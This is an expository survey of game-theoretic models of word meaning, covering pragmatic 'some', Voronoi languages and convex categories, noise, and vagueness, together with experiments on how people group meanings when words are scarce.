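The simplicity scores that Brochhagen and colleagues use depend on which concepts count as basic. "None or all" is the most complex of their six meanings, but they note that it would be one of the simplest if learners had a basic concept for it. In a dissertation on the same model, Brochhagen rejects the objection that the loose "some" wins merely because learners prefer it, since the useless lexicon has a higher prior and still loses when speakers are reliable enough. This shows that the prior alone doesn't decide the outcome, but the choice between a loose and an exact "some" does depend on learners' bias. In the smaller model, nearly twice as many agents had an exact "some" without the bias.

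The model leaves out another advantage of a loose "some", which is that speakers who don't know whether all the students passed can still truthfully say that some did. But as Brochhagen and colleagues note, this advantage doesn't explain why English lacks a second short word meaning "some but not all" for speakers who do know.

Pragmatic communication may also spread because of the mistakes learners make. In *Modelling Cultural Evolution of Pragmatic Communication When Language Co-develops with Perspective-taking*, Kapron-King, Kirby and Woensdregt simulated learners who had to infer a speaker's lexicon, perspective on the world and way of communicating at the same time. Even without selection for communicative success, populations were more likely to end up with pragmatic agents and an ambiguous lexicon than with literal agents and an exact one.

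According to Kapron-King and colleagues, this happens because learners can easily mistake a literal speaker for a pragmatic speaker with a different lexicon. They are less likely to make the opposite mistake, because pragmatic speakers vary their words with the context and literal speakers don't. Populations therefore drift into pragmatic communication more easily than out of it. Brochhagen and colleagues give an abstract example of how strong such an effect can be. Three types start out equally likely, but data from the second and third often look like data from the first. If learners strongly favour the most likely type, the first type grows to half the population, even though no bias favours it.

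### If reasoning takes effort

Neither model by Brochhagen and colleagues penalises agents for reasoning. In the three-meaning model, reasoning raises the success of agents with a loose lexicon from 0.75 to 0.89, so a penalty of more than 0.14 per exchange would outweigh the benefit. A smaller penalty would still widen the gap between these agents and literal agents with exact words. For the smaller model, Brochhagen and colleagues expect only a substantial penalty to outweigh the advantages of reasoning with a loose lexicon.

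Several experiments suggest that people need extra time or effort to infer "not all" from "some", though others have not found this. Brochhagen and colleagues suggest that frequent inferences might become part of a word's literal meaning, which would save this effort, while rare ones remain inferences. "Some" does not seem to fit this idea well, since it is very common, yet most linguists think it has kept its loose meaning.

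### If speaker and listener expect different things

An ambiguous word is risky if the listener expects a different topic from the one the speaker has in mind. Brochhagen models agents who start with different priors and don't know each other's. There are two meanings, each with its own exact word, and an ambiguous word that could mean either. Being understood adds 1 to the speaker's utility, while using an exact word subtracts 0.4 and using the ambiguous word subtracts 0.1. The speaker should therefore use the ambiguous word only if the listener has more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

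Both agents gradually come to expect the meanings that lead to successful exchanges. The speaker also uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about the listener's prior, based on whether the listener understood. Brochhagen simulated 10,000 pairs for 50 exchanges each, with α set to 20. The table shows the speaker's average payoff at the end. In the third column, the speaker also assumes that the listener adapts to whatever comes up in conversation.

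| How often the more common meaning comes up | Ordinary speaker | Speaker who expects the listener to adapt | Exact words only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The agents didn't need to share a prior at the start, because their priors became very similar. But many ordinary speakers never used this similarity to communicate with ambiguous words. Listeners always understand exact words, so a speaker who uses only exact words learns nothing about what the listener expects. One early misunderstanding can make a speaker avoid ambiguous words permanently. Speakers who expect the listener to adapt don't have this problem, but when both meanings are equally common, they use ambiguous words too often and do worse than if they had used only exact words.

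People seem less careful than these speakers. Brochhagen describes an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues in which participants avoided calling an object a "bat" when baseball bats of different sizes were in view. They avoided the word less when the other object was the animal, although "bat" was ambiguous then too. Brochhagen suggests speakers may rely on context to resolve familiar ambiguities because it usually does.

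Even if speakers and listeners handle an ambiguous word perfectly, the next generation has to learn that it is ambiguous. In Brochhagen's dissertation, a version of the coevolution model with several contexts produces ambiguous lexicons only if agents talk in a mixture of contexts that differ in which meanings are common. Someone who hears "bat" only at baseball games has little reason to think it has a second meaning. If one meaning is common everywhere, or no meaning stands out in any context, the model produces exact lexicons.

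## What changes in equilibrium when some meanings are closer than others?

Context usually shows which kind of "bat" a speaker means, so one word can cover two different things. Context helps less with colour words. People can distinguish many more shades than they have words for, so a listener who hears "blue" has to guess which shade the speaker saw. The size of the error depends on which shades share the word.

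Suppose a point is drawn at random, with equal probability, from positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the sender has two signals. If only exact guesses succeed, every grouping of the points that uses both signals does equally well, because the receiver can name only one point for each signal and so is right half the time. Suppose instead that the players lose the square of the distance between the point and the guess, and that the receiver can also guess positions between the points. The best guess for each group is then the mean of its points.

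| Grouping | Receiver's guesses | Success rate if only exact guesses pay | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1.5 and 3.5 | ½ | 0.25 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 1 and 3 | ½ | 0.50 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 and 3 | ½ | 1.00 |
| {2} and {1, 3, 4} | 2 and 2.67 | ½ | 1.17 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 2.5 and 2.5 | ½ | 1.25 |

The last grouping is no better than having no signals, because the receiver guesses 2.5 either way. The first is the best, and it is the only strict equilibrium. With {1, 3} and {2, 4}, for example, the receiver guesses 2 and 3. The sender then does better by using the first signal for points 1 and 2 and the second for points 3 and 4, which is the first grouping.

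This game has no strict equilibrium when only exact guesses are rewarded. The sender fails to communicate two of the four points whichever signal it uses, because the receiver never guesses them. When closer guesses are rewarded more, the sender has a reason to prefer one signal even if the receiver can't guess exactly.

### Voronoi languages

Franke and Correia (2016), in *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games*, define similarity-maximising (or "sim-max") games, in which the receiver guesses the meaning and there are typically far fewer signals than meanings. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, worked out the strict equilibria of such games when the meanings fill a continuous region, such as a line segment or a square. If the sender uses word w(t) for meaning t, and the receiver responds to word w with the guess i(w), their average loss is

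L = ∫ ℓ(‖t − i(w(t))‖) F(dt)

Here ‖t − i‖ is the straight-line distance between meaning and guess, ℓ turns distance into loss, and F describes how likely each meaning is. The loss must grow at least in proportion to distance, and most of the examples use squared distance. The similarity formula that Carlsson and Dubhashi use for colours gives nearly the same results as squared distance for similar shades, but for very different colours, similarity levels off near zero while squared distance keeps growing.

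Each player's best reply is simple:

- **Sender:** use the word whose guess is nearest to the meaning. This divides the region into cells, one for each word, which mathematicians call a Voronoi partition.
- **Receiver:** for each word, guess the point with the lowest average loss over that word's cell. With squared distance, this is the mean of the meanings in the cell.

In a Voronoi language, both conditions hold. The receiver's guess works as the word's prototype, such as a typical blue, but the players don't need to start with any prototypes.

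Jäger and colleagues proved that the strict equilibria are exactly the Voronoi languages that use every word. If the sender never used some word, the receiver could change its guess for that word and do equally well. If two words led to the same guess, the sender could swap them and do equally well. A strict equilibrium therefore uses every word, with a different guess for each. Conversely, in a Voronoi language that uses every word, each player has only one best reply, because the sender is indifferent only on the borders between cells and a meaning has zero probability of falling on one.

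The language with the lowest possible loss is a Voronoi language that uses every word, because if a word were spare, the players could lower the loss by using it to divide an existing category. Some Voronoi languages have a higher loss.

### Why the categories are convex

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a ring or a crescent is not. To see why Voronoi cells are convex, take two words with guesses x and y. The first word is better for meaning t if

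‖t − x‖² < ‖t − y‖²

When both sides are multiplied out, ‖t‖² appears on each and cancels, leaving

2t · (y − x) < ‖y‖² − ‖x‖²

This condition is linear in t, so the meanings that satisfy it form a convex region on one side of a straight border halfway between x and y. A word's cell contains the meanings for which that word is better than every other word, so the cell is the overlap of several such regions. The cell is therefore convex, because any overlap of convex regions is convex.

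The proof doesn't depend on how common each meaning is. It does depend on measuring distance in straight lines.

### Finding the equilibria

Suppose the meanings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are two words, and loss is squared distance. If the border is at K, the receiver guesses the middle of each cell, K/2 and (1 + K)/2. The sender wants the border halfway between the two guesses, so

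K = ½ · [K/2 + (1 + K)/2] = ¼ + K/2

The only solution is K = ½, with guesses at ¼ and ¾. The average loss is 1/48, or about 0.021, compared with 0.083 if the receiver always guesses ½. Players who take turns choosing their best reply approach this solution quickly, because each round halves the border's distance from the middle. A border at 0.8 moves to 0.65 and then to 0.575. Statisticians use the same procedure, called k-means clustering, to sort data into groups.

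A Voronoi language with two words can divide a square with sides of length 1 either into two equal rectangles, with an average loss of 5/48 (about 0.104), or along a diagonal, with an average loss of 1/9 (about 0.111). Both are strict equilibria, but Jäger and colleagues showed that the diagonal division is unstable under the replicator dynamics.

Best replies also lead away from the diagonal. Suppose the border passes through the centre of the square with slope m, so that m = 1 is a diagonal and m = 0 is a horizontal border. If the receiver moves its guesses to the means of the two cells, and the sender then redraws the border halfway between them, the new slope is

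2m / (3 − m²)

A slope of exactly 1 stays the same, but a slope of 0.9 falls to 0.82, then 0.71, then 0.57, and continues towards zero. The diagonal is a strict equilibrium because a single player who abandons it does worse. But a population can leave it, because people who tilt both their border and their guesses understand each other slightly better.

On a rectangle, a population can get stuck with the worse of two languages. If the sides are 1.2 and 1, the average loss is 0.113 when the words divide the longer side and 0.141 when they divide the shorter one. Yet Jäger and colleagues proved that the second language is stable as long as the longer side is less than √(3/2), or about 1.22, times the shorter one. Each round of best replies multiplies a slight tilt in the border by

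⅔ · (longer side / shorter side)²

Below the critical ratio, this factor is less than 1, so the tilt disappears. Above it, the tilt grows until the words divide the longer side.

A population that moves slightly away from a stable language may not return to it. Suppose everyone on the line segment puts the border at 0.6 instead of 0.5 and guesses 0.35 and 0.85. Their average loss is 0.026, compared with 0.021 for speakers of the best language. But when speakers of the two languages meet, the average loss is 0.028. A few speakers of the better language would therefore do worse than the people around them. If these were the only two languages, the worse one could persist.

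With more words, Jäger and colleagues relied partly on simulations. Their program repeatedly draws random meanings, assigns each to the nearest guess, and moves each guess to the mean of the meanings assigned to it. In one run with three words on a square, the program began at an inefficient equilibrium, paused at another and then settled on the best one. A grid of square categories is stable when there are few words, but with many words a hexagonal grid replaces it. Apart from edge effects, the average loss with n words is 0.192/n for triangles, 0.167/n for squares and 0.160/n for hexagons.

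### Common meanings get finer words

If some meanings are more common than others, the best categories are no longer equal in size. They are smaller where meanings are common, because the players benefit from precision there more often. Suppose that on the line segment, meanings near 0 are the most common and their probability falls steadily to zero at 1. The border between two words then moves from 0.5 to about 0.38, and the receiver's guesses are about 0.18 and 0.59. The sender uses the first word 62 per cent of the time, although it covers only 38 per cent of the segment. Jäger and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on a square.

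Frequencies can also reduce the number of possible languages. If all points on a disc are equally likely, rotating one stable partition produces another, so there are infinitely many. In *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, Jäger instead considers a colour circle on which only red, yellow, green and blue are common. They lie in that order around the edge, with green and blue closest together and red and yellow the next closest. Each has a probability of about 25 per cent, but red is slightly more common than green, green than blue, and blue than yellow.

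In this game, a guess halfway between two colours is not very similar to either, so the receiver does best to guess close to the most common colour in each group. If a sender with two words uses one for red and the other for everything else, the receiver guesses red for the first word and green for the second. But yellow is closer to red than to green, so the sender would do better to use the first word for yellow too. By checking every possibility this way, Jäger found only one stable two-word system, which groups red with yellow and green with blue.

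With three words for red, yellow, green and blue, two systems are stable. The first uses a single word for green and blue, and the second uses a single word for red and yellow. In Jäger's simulation of a population with random mutations, the first system held for 18,847 of the 20,000 generations and the second for 1,054. The first harms communication less because green and blue are the two most similar colours.

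The population never switched from the first system to the second, so it probably used the second only near the start. If so, the exact share of time spent in each depends on how long the simulation ran. Jäger argues theoretically that the share spent in the favoured system approaches 100 per cent as mutations become rarer. He chose the colours' positions and frequencies as an illustration, so the simulation can't show that this process shaped the colour words of real languages.

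### When words are misheard

Bauch (2024), in *Effects of noise on the grammar of languages*, adds the possibility that the receiver hears a different word from the one the sender chose. On the line segment with two words, if the receiver mishears with probability p, its best guesses are

½ − (1 − 2p)/4 and ½ + (1 − 2p)/4

With p = 0.1, the guesses move from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.3 and 0.7. The receiver guesses closer to the middle to reduce the error when it mishears a word. When p reaches 0.5, the words carry no information and the receiver always guesses the middle.

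With squared loss, the categories remain convex. The sender now compares average losses over all the words the receiver might hear, but ‖t‖² still cancels, so the borders are still straight. They also remain sharp, unlike the borders of real words such as "hot", so noise alone doesn't explain why words are vague.

But noise can make the choice of labels matter. Bauch considers the two-letter words AA, AB, BA and BB, where the receiver mishears each letter independently with probability p. AA is then more likely to be mistaken for AB than for BB. The table shows the average loss for four equally large categories on a square.

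| Categories | Position of AA and BB | Loss with no noise | Loss with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Opposite | 0.042 | 0.087 |
| Squares | Next to each other | 0.042 | 0.101 |
| Triangles | Opposite | 0.056 | 0.096 |
| Triangles | Next to each other | 0.056 | 0.108 |

The labels matter only when there is noise. Giving the most different words to the most different meanings is then better, because the most likely mistakes are small ones. Once p exceeds about 0.06, well-labelled triangles are better than badly labelled squares. But in Bauch's simulations, squares were stable with either set of labels, so populations can get stuck with badly chosen labels.

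Noise can also make some words hardly worth using. With the same four words on a line segment, each word covers a quarter of the line when there is no noise. At p = 0.1, the best language gives each of the two middle words only about 13 per cent of the line, and at p = 0.2 only about 7 per cent. As noise increases further, the middle words disappear, and AA and BB each cover half the line. Bauch found a similar effect with four equally likely meanings at −2, −1, 1 and 2. Above p = 0.05 or so, using only AA and BB is better, even though there are enough words for every meaning.

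### When the sender wants a different guess

A seller may want buyers to think a car is a little better than it is. *Distorted Voronoi Languages* (Förster and Riedel, 2011) models such conflicts by assuming that when the true meaning is t, the sender wants the receiver to guess t + m, while the receiver wants to guess t.

On the line segment with two words, the sender now puts the border at the point where t + m is halfway between the guesses. This gives

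K = ½ − 2m

with guesses at ¼ − m and ¾ − m. If m = 0.1, the sender uses the word for the upper part of the line for everything above 0.3. The receiver allows for the exaggeration and guesses 0.65 on hearing that word, instead of 0.75. If m is 0.25 or more, the border would reach the end of the line, and no strict equilibrium with two words exists.

Förster and Riedel proved that strict equilibria always survive if the bias is small enough. They can also survive a large bias in a direction that the words don't describe. For example, if two words divide a square into left and right halves, the equilibrium survives no matter how much higher or lower the sender wants the guess to be.

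### Are natural concepts convex?

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that people represent things as points in a space where similar things are close together. On his account, natural properties, such as those that simple adjectives describe, are convex regions of this space. If two shades are red, so is every shade between them. This would distinguish "red" from properties that philosophers have invented, such as "green before a certain date and blue after it". Jäger argues in *The evolution of convex categories* (2007) that convexity need not be a basic assumption, because it can result from the evolution of communication.

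The strongest evidence for convexity concerns colour. In *Natural color categories are convex sets*, Jäger used CIELAB distances and found that data from the World Color Survey support convex colour categories in all the world's languages. Before testing for convexity, Jäger reduced the data to a few dominant features, which might have removed some irregularities. There is less evidence outside colour. In an experiment by Igor Douven, people classified vessels as bowls or vases, and with few exceptions their categories were consistent with convexity.

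Hernández-Conde objects in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that Gärdenfors's use of the signalling result is circular. The signalling model assumes straight-line distance, which already guarantees convex Voronoi cells. When people judge two qualities separately, city-block distance, the sum of the differences in each quality, often fits their judgements better.

City-block distance can produce categories that are not convex. Suppose two words have guesses at (0, 0) and (12, 4). The point (7, 0) is 7 from the first guess and 9 from the second, and (3, 8) is 11 from the first and 13 from the second, so the first word covers both points. But the point halfway between them, (5, 4), is 9 from the first guess and 7 from the second, so the second word covers it.

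Hernández-Conde argues that categories can fail to be convex even with straight-line distance. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox might hesitate to call a new animal a fox. If distances from the typical fox count double, the category "fox" becomes a disc inside "dog", which leaves a hole in "dog". Hernández-Conde proposes the weaker requirement that categories be star-shaped, meaning that a category includes everything on a straight line between its prototype and any of its members, but not necessarily everything between two ordinary members. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, also prefer star-shaped regions. With city-block distance only a rectangle is convex, and a rectangle of ages and heights can't represent the fact that older children tend to be taller.

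Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, replies that convexity is a prediction that experiments could refute. If it were guaranteed, we could learn nothing from it about how people think. Gärdenfors also denies assuming that all concepts come from Voronoi partitions, citing words such as "long" and "short", which cover convex regions but have no prototypes. Gärdenfors knows of no psychological data that support weighting distances as in the dog and fox example.

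Hernández-Conde is right that the signalling result can't show that people judge similarity by straight-line distance. But the choice of distance measure doesn't produce convex categories by itself. Closer guesses must also earn more, and senders must choose their words to suit those rewards. In the game with four points on a line, scattered groups do just as well as compact ones if only exact guesses earn a reward. The model therefore gives a reason to expect convex categories where straight-line distance fits people's judgements, as it does fairly well for colour.

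### What remains arbitrary

Similarity restricts the shape of categories much more than it restricts their names. With straight-line distance and no noise, every strict equilibrium has convex categories, but there are n! equally good ways to assign n words to the same categories. On the line segment, the borders have only one possible position, so equilibria differ only in which word names which category.

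In other games, the categories can be partly arbitrary. A square can be divided equally well into left and right or into top and bottom. On the rectangle and the colour circle, one stable system is better than another, but a population can still end up with the worse one because of its history. Which of these systems a community uses can therefore be a matter of convention in Lewis's sense, though the convexity of the categories cannot, because every strict equilibrium of these games has convex categories.

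Similarity also affects how closely speaker and listener need to agree. They still mostly understand each other if their borders differ slightly. But if they assign the two words on the line segment the opposite way round, their average loss is 0.271, much worse than the 0.083 they would get without signals. Using different partitions can also do harm. On the square, if the speaker uses the words for left and right while the listener takes them to mean top and bottom, the average loss is 0.229, compared with 0.167 if the listener ignores the speaker and always guesses the centre.

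## Do simulated learners and people arrive at categories built on similarity?

In games that reward close guesses, the strict equilibria are Voronoi languages, which divide the meanings into compact categories with sharp borders. A community that had such a language could keep it, but learners might never find it. Barrett's urn learners failed in more than half of the runs with only eight meanings, and people can distinguish far more than eight colours. Most words for things like colours also lack sharp borders, which the equilibria alone do not explain.

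### Learning from near misses

In *The Evolution of Vagueness*, O'Connor (2013) simulated urn learners playing a game whose meanings lie along a line, like temperatures. Both players get the highest payoff when the receiver's act matches the meaning exactly, and the payoff falls along a bell curve as the act gets further from the meaning. Each player adds a number of balls equal to the payoff, so a near miss strengthens their choices almost as much as an exact match.

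With these payoffs, learners can develop successful signals for hundreds of meanings. They usually give neighbouring meanings the same signal, and the receiver responds with acts near the middle of the group. O'Connor suggests that large games become manageable because they have fewer equilibria in which learners can get stuck. The table shows the number of equilibria in which neither player randomises. Where it gives two numbers, the count depends on how quickly the payoff falls with distance.

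| Meanings | Signals | Equilibria if only exact matches pay | Equilibria if closer acts pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 10 or 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 55 | 16 or 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 87 | 57 or 63 |

Many of the equilibria that disappear have scattered categories, or a receiver who chooses an act at the edge of a category. Learners still sometimes end up with scattered categories or synonyms, but much less often than we would expect from the size of the game.

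Plain urn learners, however, have to learn about each meaning separately. A sender who has often used "hot" successfully at 30 degrees still chooses at random the first time the temperature is 31. O'Connor therefore tested learners who generalise. After a success, they also add balls for similar meanings and acts. Psychologists have observed such generalisation in many species, and a 1960 review covered 127 studies. In a notorious 1920 experiment, an infant whom researchers had taught to fear a white rat also became afraid of a rabbit and a fur coat.

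One of O'Connor's examples has ten meanings, ten acts and two signals, a and b. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind.

1. Chance picks meaning 5, and the sender happens to send a.
2. The receiver happens to choose act 6. This misses by one step, so the payoff is about 4.6 out of a possible 5.
3. The sender adds 4.6 balls for signal a to the urn for meaning 5.
4. The sender also adds balls for signal a to the urns for nearby meanings. An urn *k* steps away gets 4.6 · exp(−*k*²/2) balls.

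| Meaning | Balls added for signal a | Chance of sending a next time | The same chance for a plain urn learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 and 6 | 2.8 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The receiver generalises in the same way, adding 4.6 balls for act 6 to the urn for signal a, 2.8 for each of acts 5 and 7, and so on. After signal a, the receiver now chooses act 5, 6 or 7 with a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for a plain learner.

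### Speed against precision

Generalising helps most when there are many meanings and few signals. O'Connor simulated a game with 1,000 meanings and four signals for a million rounds, and measured the players' payoff as a share of the best possible. Plain learners reached 0.41 on average, and learners who generalised widely reached 0.89. A receiver who ignored the signals and always guessed the middle of the line would get about 0.25.

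Generalising works less well when categories are small. In a game with 200 meanings and 40 signals, each signal covers only about five meanings, so a learner who generalises widely keeps strengthening signals where they don't belong. The widest generalisation that O'Connor tried did best after 100,000 rounds, but a narrower one was ahead after a million and a still narrower one after ten million. With 50 meanings and 10 signals, narrow learners overtook wide ones much sooner because there was less to learn.

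Generalising also limits how precise a learner can become. *Evolving to Generalize* (O'Connor 2015) models a single agent, without a partner, learning which act suits each situation. The simplest case has two equally likely situations and two acts. The right act earns 2 and the wrong one earns 1. The learner adds that many balls to the urn for the current situation and a tenth as many to the other urn.

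Let *p* be the long-run probability of choosing the right act. In the urn for situation 1, balls for the right act come from correct choices in situation 1, at a rate of 2*p*, and from mistakes in situation 2, at a rate of 0.1(1 − *p*). Balls for the wrong act arrive at rates of 1 − *p* and 0.2*p*. The learner's behaviour stops changing when *p* equals the share of new balls that are for the right act:

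p = (1.9p + 0.1) / (1.1p + 1.1)

The solution is about 0.84, so this learner will still choose the wrong act about one time in six however long it practises, whereas a plain learner eventually stops making mistakes.

If the world keeps changing, a learner that never stops making mistakes can still do better than one that eventually stops. O'Connor modelled a population that faces a new set of 100 situations every 1,000 rounds, so each situation comes up only about ten times. Of five learning rules, ranging from no generalisation to very wide generalisation, the middle one earned the most and would take over the population. Earlier theorists had argued that evolution should favour only rules that eventually learn the best strategy, but they ignored what animals earn while they are still learning.

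All these comparisons are with plain urn learning, which may not be how people learn signals. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), experiments suggest that people tend to repeat what works and, somewhat reluctantly, to change after a failure. In simulations, this rule establishes conventions much faster than plain urn learning. People may therefore need generalisation less than O'Connor's figure of 0.41 for plain learners suggests, though no one could learn 1,000 meanings separately very quickly.

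### Why borders stay blurred

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A summer day of 35 degrees is clearly hot and one of 10 degrees clearly isn't, but at 24 degrees people may hesitate. In signalling games, modellers usually represent a borderline case as a meaning for which the sender sometimes uses one signal and sometimes another.

The economist Barton Lipman showed that such hesitation cannot help players who want the same outcome. Suppose a sender says "warm" half the time and "hot" half the time for the same temperature. If one word leads to a better guess, the sender should always use it. If both lead to equally good guesses, the sender loses nothing by always using the same one. A vague language is therefore never better than the best precise one, and is usually worse.

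In *Vagueness, Signaling & Bounded Rationality*, Franke, Jäger and van Rooij consider several benefits that others have claimed for vagueness. One is that "tall" can describe both ordinary men and basketball players, but it could have a precise meaning in each context. Another is that "tall" speeds up a search because it divides people into tall, short and average, while a precise word would divide them only into tall and not tall. Franke and colleagues reply that this is an argument for having more categories, which could all be precise. Vague words can also help when speaker and listener have conflicting interests, but people use them even with those they want to help.

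If vagueness has no benefit of its own, it may result from a limitation of the people who use language. Égré and Spector (2024) mention two that others have proposed: our limited ability to tell similar things apart and the way we acquire concepts.

O'Connor's model is about learning. When the sender succeeds with "hot" at a temperature near the border, this also strengthens "hot" for slightly lower temperatures, where "warm" is more common. Successes with "warm" do the reverse, so neither word can take over the border region. O'Connor measures the vagueness at each meaning as

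1 − (probability of the commonest signal − probability of the next commonest)

The vagueness of a meaning is 0 if the sender always uses the same signal for it and 1 if two signals are equally likely. Average vagueness across all meanings rose as learners generalised more widely, both with 20 meanings and three signals and with 100 meanings and five signals.

Franke and colleagues attribute vagueness to noise in people's choices. Like the RSA speaker, their players choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(λ · payoff), where λ corresponds to α. The players are in equilibrium when each responds in this noisy way to the other's actual behaviour.

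With two meanings and two signals, random signalling is the only equilibrium when λ is at most 2. At λ = 3, there are also two equilibria in which each player follows a shared code 93 per cent of the time. With 100 meanings on a line and three signals, useful signals appear when λ is above about 4. At λ = 20, each signal covers about a third of the line, and its probability falls smoothly near the borders. The receiver's guesses vary around the centre of each category, so the prototypes are blurred too.

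In a different model by Franke and colleagues, players choose rationally but remember only the last 200 rounds. The borders between their categories move back and forth as old rounds drop out of memory. The borders look blurred when averaged over thousands of rounds, but each speaker's are sharp at any one moment. Franke and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because people hesitate over borderline cases even on a single occasion.

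Strangely, noisy choice can make a sender less likely to say "tall" for an extremely tall person than for a moderately tall one. Suppose heights run from 0 to 1, and the receiver guesses 0.25 for "short" and 0.75 for "tall". If the payoff falls quickly with distance, neither word leads to a good guess for someone at 1, so the sender gains little by choosing one over the other. Using the similarity formula of Franke and colleagues with a width of 0.1 and λ = 20, a sender would say "tall" 99.8 per cent of the time for someone at 0.6 but only 71 per cent of the time for someone at 1.

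Franke and Correia point out this problem and avoid it by putting the noise in perception. Their agents copy what works for others but can mistake one meaning for a similar one, such as a giant for a slightly shorter giant, though not for a dwarf. People often make such mistakes in experiments. In one by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, two people had to identify 16 semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line. One was right only 44 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent.

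From one step to the next, the share of senders who use signal *m* for meaning *t* changes according to

new share ∝ (chance of seeing someone use m when the meaning looks like t) · (expected payoff of m for t)

Without confusion, the first factor is the current share, and the rule becomes the replicator dynamics. When there is confusion, the first factor also includes signals others use for similar meanings, so successful signals spread to neighbouring meanings even though no individual generalises.

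Franke and Correia simulated games with two signals and between 6 and 90 meanings, running each combination of settings 50 times. The table compares two runs with 90 meanings. The payoffs are shares of the maximum, calculated as if nobody misperceived a meaning.

| | No confusion | Slight confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Sharp but scattered | Compact with blurred borders |
| Payoff | 0.99 | 0.95 |
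| Time to settle | Still changing after 200 steps | 99 steps |

Under the paper's formula, even with the "slight" confusion in this example, an agent away from the ends of the line identifies the exact meaning only about one time in eight, but most mistakes are within a few steps of the correct meaning. With enough confusion, every run settled on compact categories.

### Is vagueness only a by-product?

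In each of these models, vagueness is a side effect that lowers the payoff. One objection is that the modellers have built the vagueness in. O'Connor accepts that generalising learners are bound to develop vague signals, but replies that the results of every mathematical model follow from its assumptions. A model should be judged by whether its assumptions are natural, and there is plenty of independent evidence that animals and people generalise.

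A more serious problem is that faster learning might not require permanent vagueness. O'Connor notes that animals also learn to discriminate between similar things when doing so benefits them. A learner could generalise at first and become more precise later, learning quickly without giving up accuracy. The need for speed is therefore a better explanation of why new words are vague than of why "tall" is still vague to people who have used it all their lives. Perceptual confusion could last a lifetime, but it cannot be the whole explanation either, because people can count 50 books exactly and still hesitate to say whether that is a large number.

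Franke and Correia found that with more confusion, independent populations divided the line more similarly, usually near the middle. Without confusion, populations that start differently can end up with different categories. In two runs with six meanings, for instance, both populations developed compact categories, but one earned 0.99 of the maximum payoff and the other only 0.89. Disregarding differences in which word named which category, members of different populations could also understand each other better at moderate levels of confusion than with none.

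*Towards an ecology of vagueness* (Correia and Franke, 2017) developed this idea into a model with several populations, where those with vague languages can sometimes come to dominate those with precise ones. This is consistent with Lipman's argument, which compares the languages that a single pair of players could use. Vague speakers may do slightly worse among themselves than precise speakers would, but better with members of other populations.

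Some philosophers would not accept any of these models as a full account of vagueness, because they think people are also unsure where the borderline cases of a word like "hot" begin. In O'Connor's model, every meaning has a definite probability for each signal, so there is a fact about which cases are borderline. O'Connor replies that the model may still explain part of the phenomenon.

### When people have too few words

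Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual Similarity and Communicative Need Shape Colexification*, tested which meanings people group together when they don't have a word for each. Pairs of people had to convey ten English nouns using seven made-up words, such as "fuwo". Six of the nouns formed three pairs of near-synonyms, such as "rain" and "drizzle", and the other four were unrelated. In each of 135 rounds, both players saw two of the nouns. The sender chose a made-up word to convey one of them, the receiver guessed which noun was meant, and both saw whether the guess was right. The players swapped roles after each round.

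In the baseline condition, every possible pair of nouns appeared three times. In the "need" condition, each pair of near-synonyms appeared 11 times, so players who used one word for "rain" and "drizzle" would often have to guess. Every noun appeared 27 times in both conditions, so the conditions differed only in which nouns appeared together.

The payoffs in this game are easy to calculate. Suppose two players have learned a vocabulary perfectly, three of their words cover two nouns each, and the receiver guesses whenever a word fits both nouns on the screen. They would then succeed this often:

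| Nouns that share a word | Baseline condition | Need condition |
|---|---|---|
| The three pairs of near-synonyms | 96.7% | 87.8% |
| Three unrelated pairs that seldom appear together | 96.7% | 97.8% |

So players in the baseline condition gain nothing by grouping similar nouns. Karjus and colleagues counted the times in the last 90 rounds that a player used a word for one noun after last using it for another. They estimated how likely it was, by the end of the game, that the two nouns in such a case were near-synonyms.

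| Participants | Pairs analysed | Baseline condition | Need condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh students | 41 of 46 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Online workers in the United States | 53 of 79 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

If players had grouped nouns at random, the figure would have been about 0.11. People therefore strongly prefer to group similar meanings, but they do it less when it causes misunderstandings. Many used one word for unrelated nouns so that they could give near-synonyms different words.

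The result in the need condition fits equilibrium theory, since players moved towards the vocabulary with the higher payoff. The baseline result needs another explanation. In a Voronoi language, similar meanings share a word because confusing them reduces the payoff only slightly, but in this game choosing "drizzle" instead of "rain" was just as wrong as choosing "fashion". Karjus and colleagues think a word is probably easier to remember when it covers two similar nouns. People may therefore form categories based on similarity even when the payoffs don't reward it.

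Two more experiments with online workers varied the design. In one, the other four nouns also formed two pairs of near-synonyms, whose members appeared together only five times per pair. Players could have grouped the nouns in these pairs and kept separate words for those they often had to tell apart, but they did not avoid grouping the frequent pairs any more than players in the earlier need condition. In the other experiment, players had ten words for the ten nouns, and the difference between the conditions disappeared. Players mostly used separate words for near-synonyms even when there was no special need, which suggests they found a few extra words easier to manage than ambiguity.

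Karjus and colleagues excluded pairs who gave fewer than about 59 per cent correct answers, since these players were probably guessing. This rule, along with a few exclusions for suspected cheating, removed between a third and a half of the pairs in the three online experiments. The results therefore describe people who managed to establish a vocabulary, and provide little evidence about why so many others failed.

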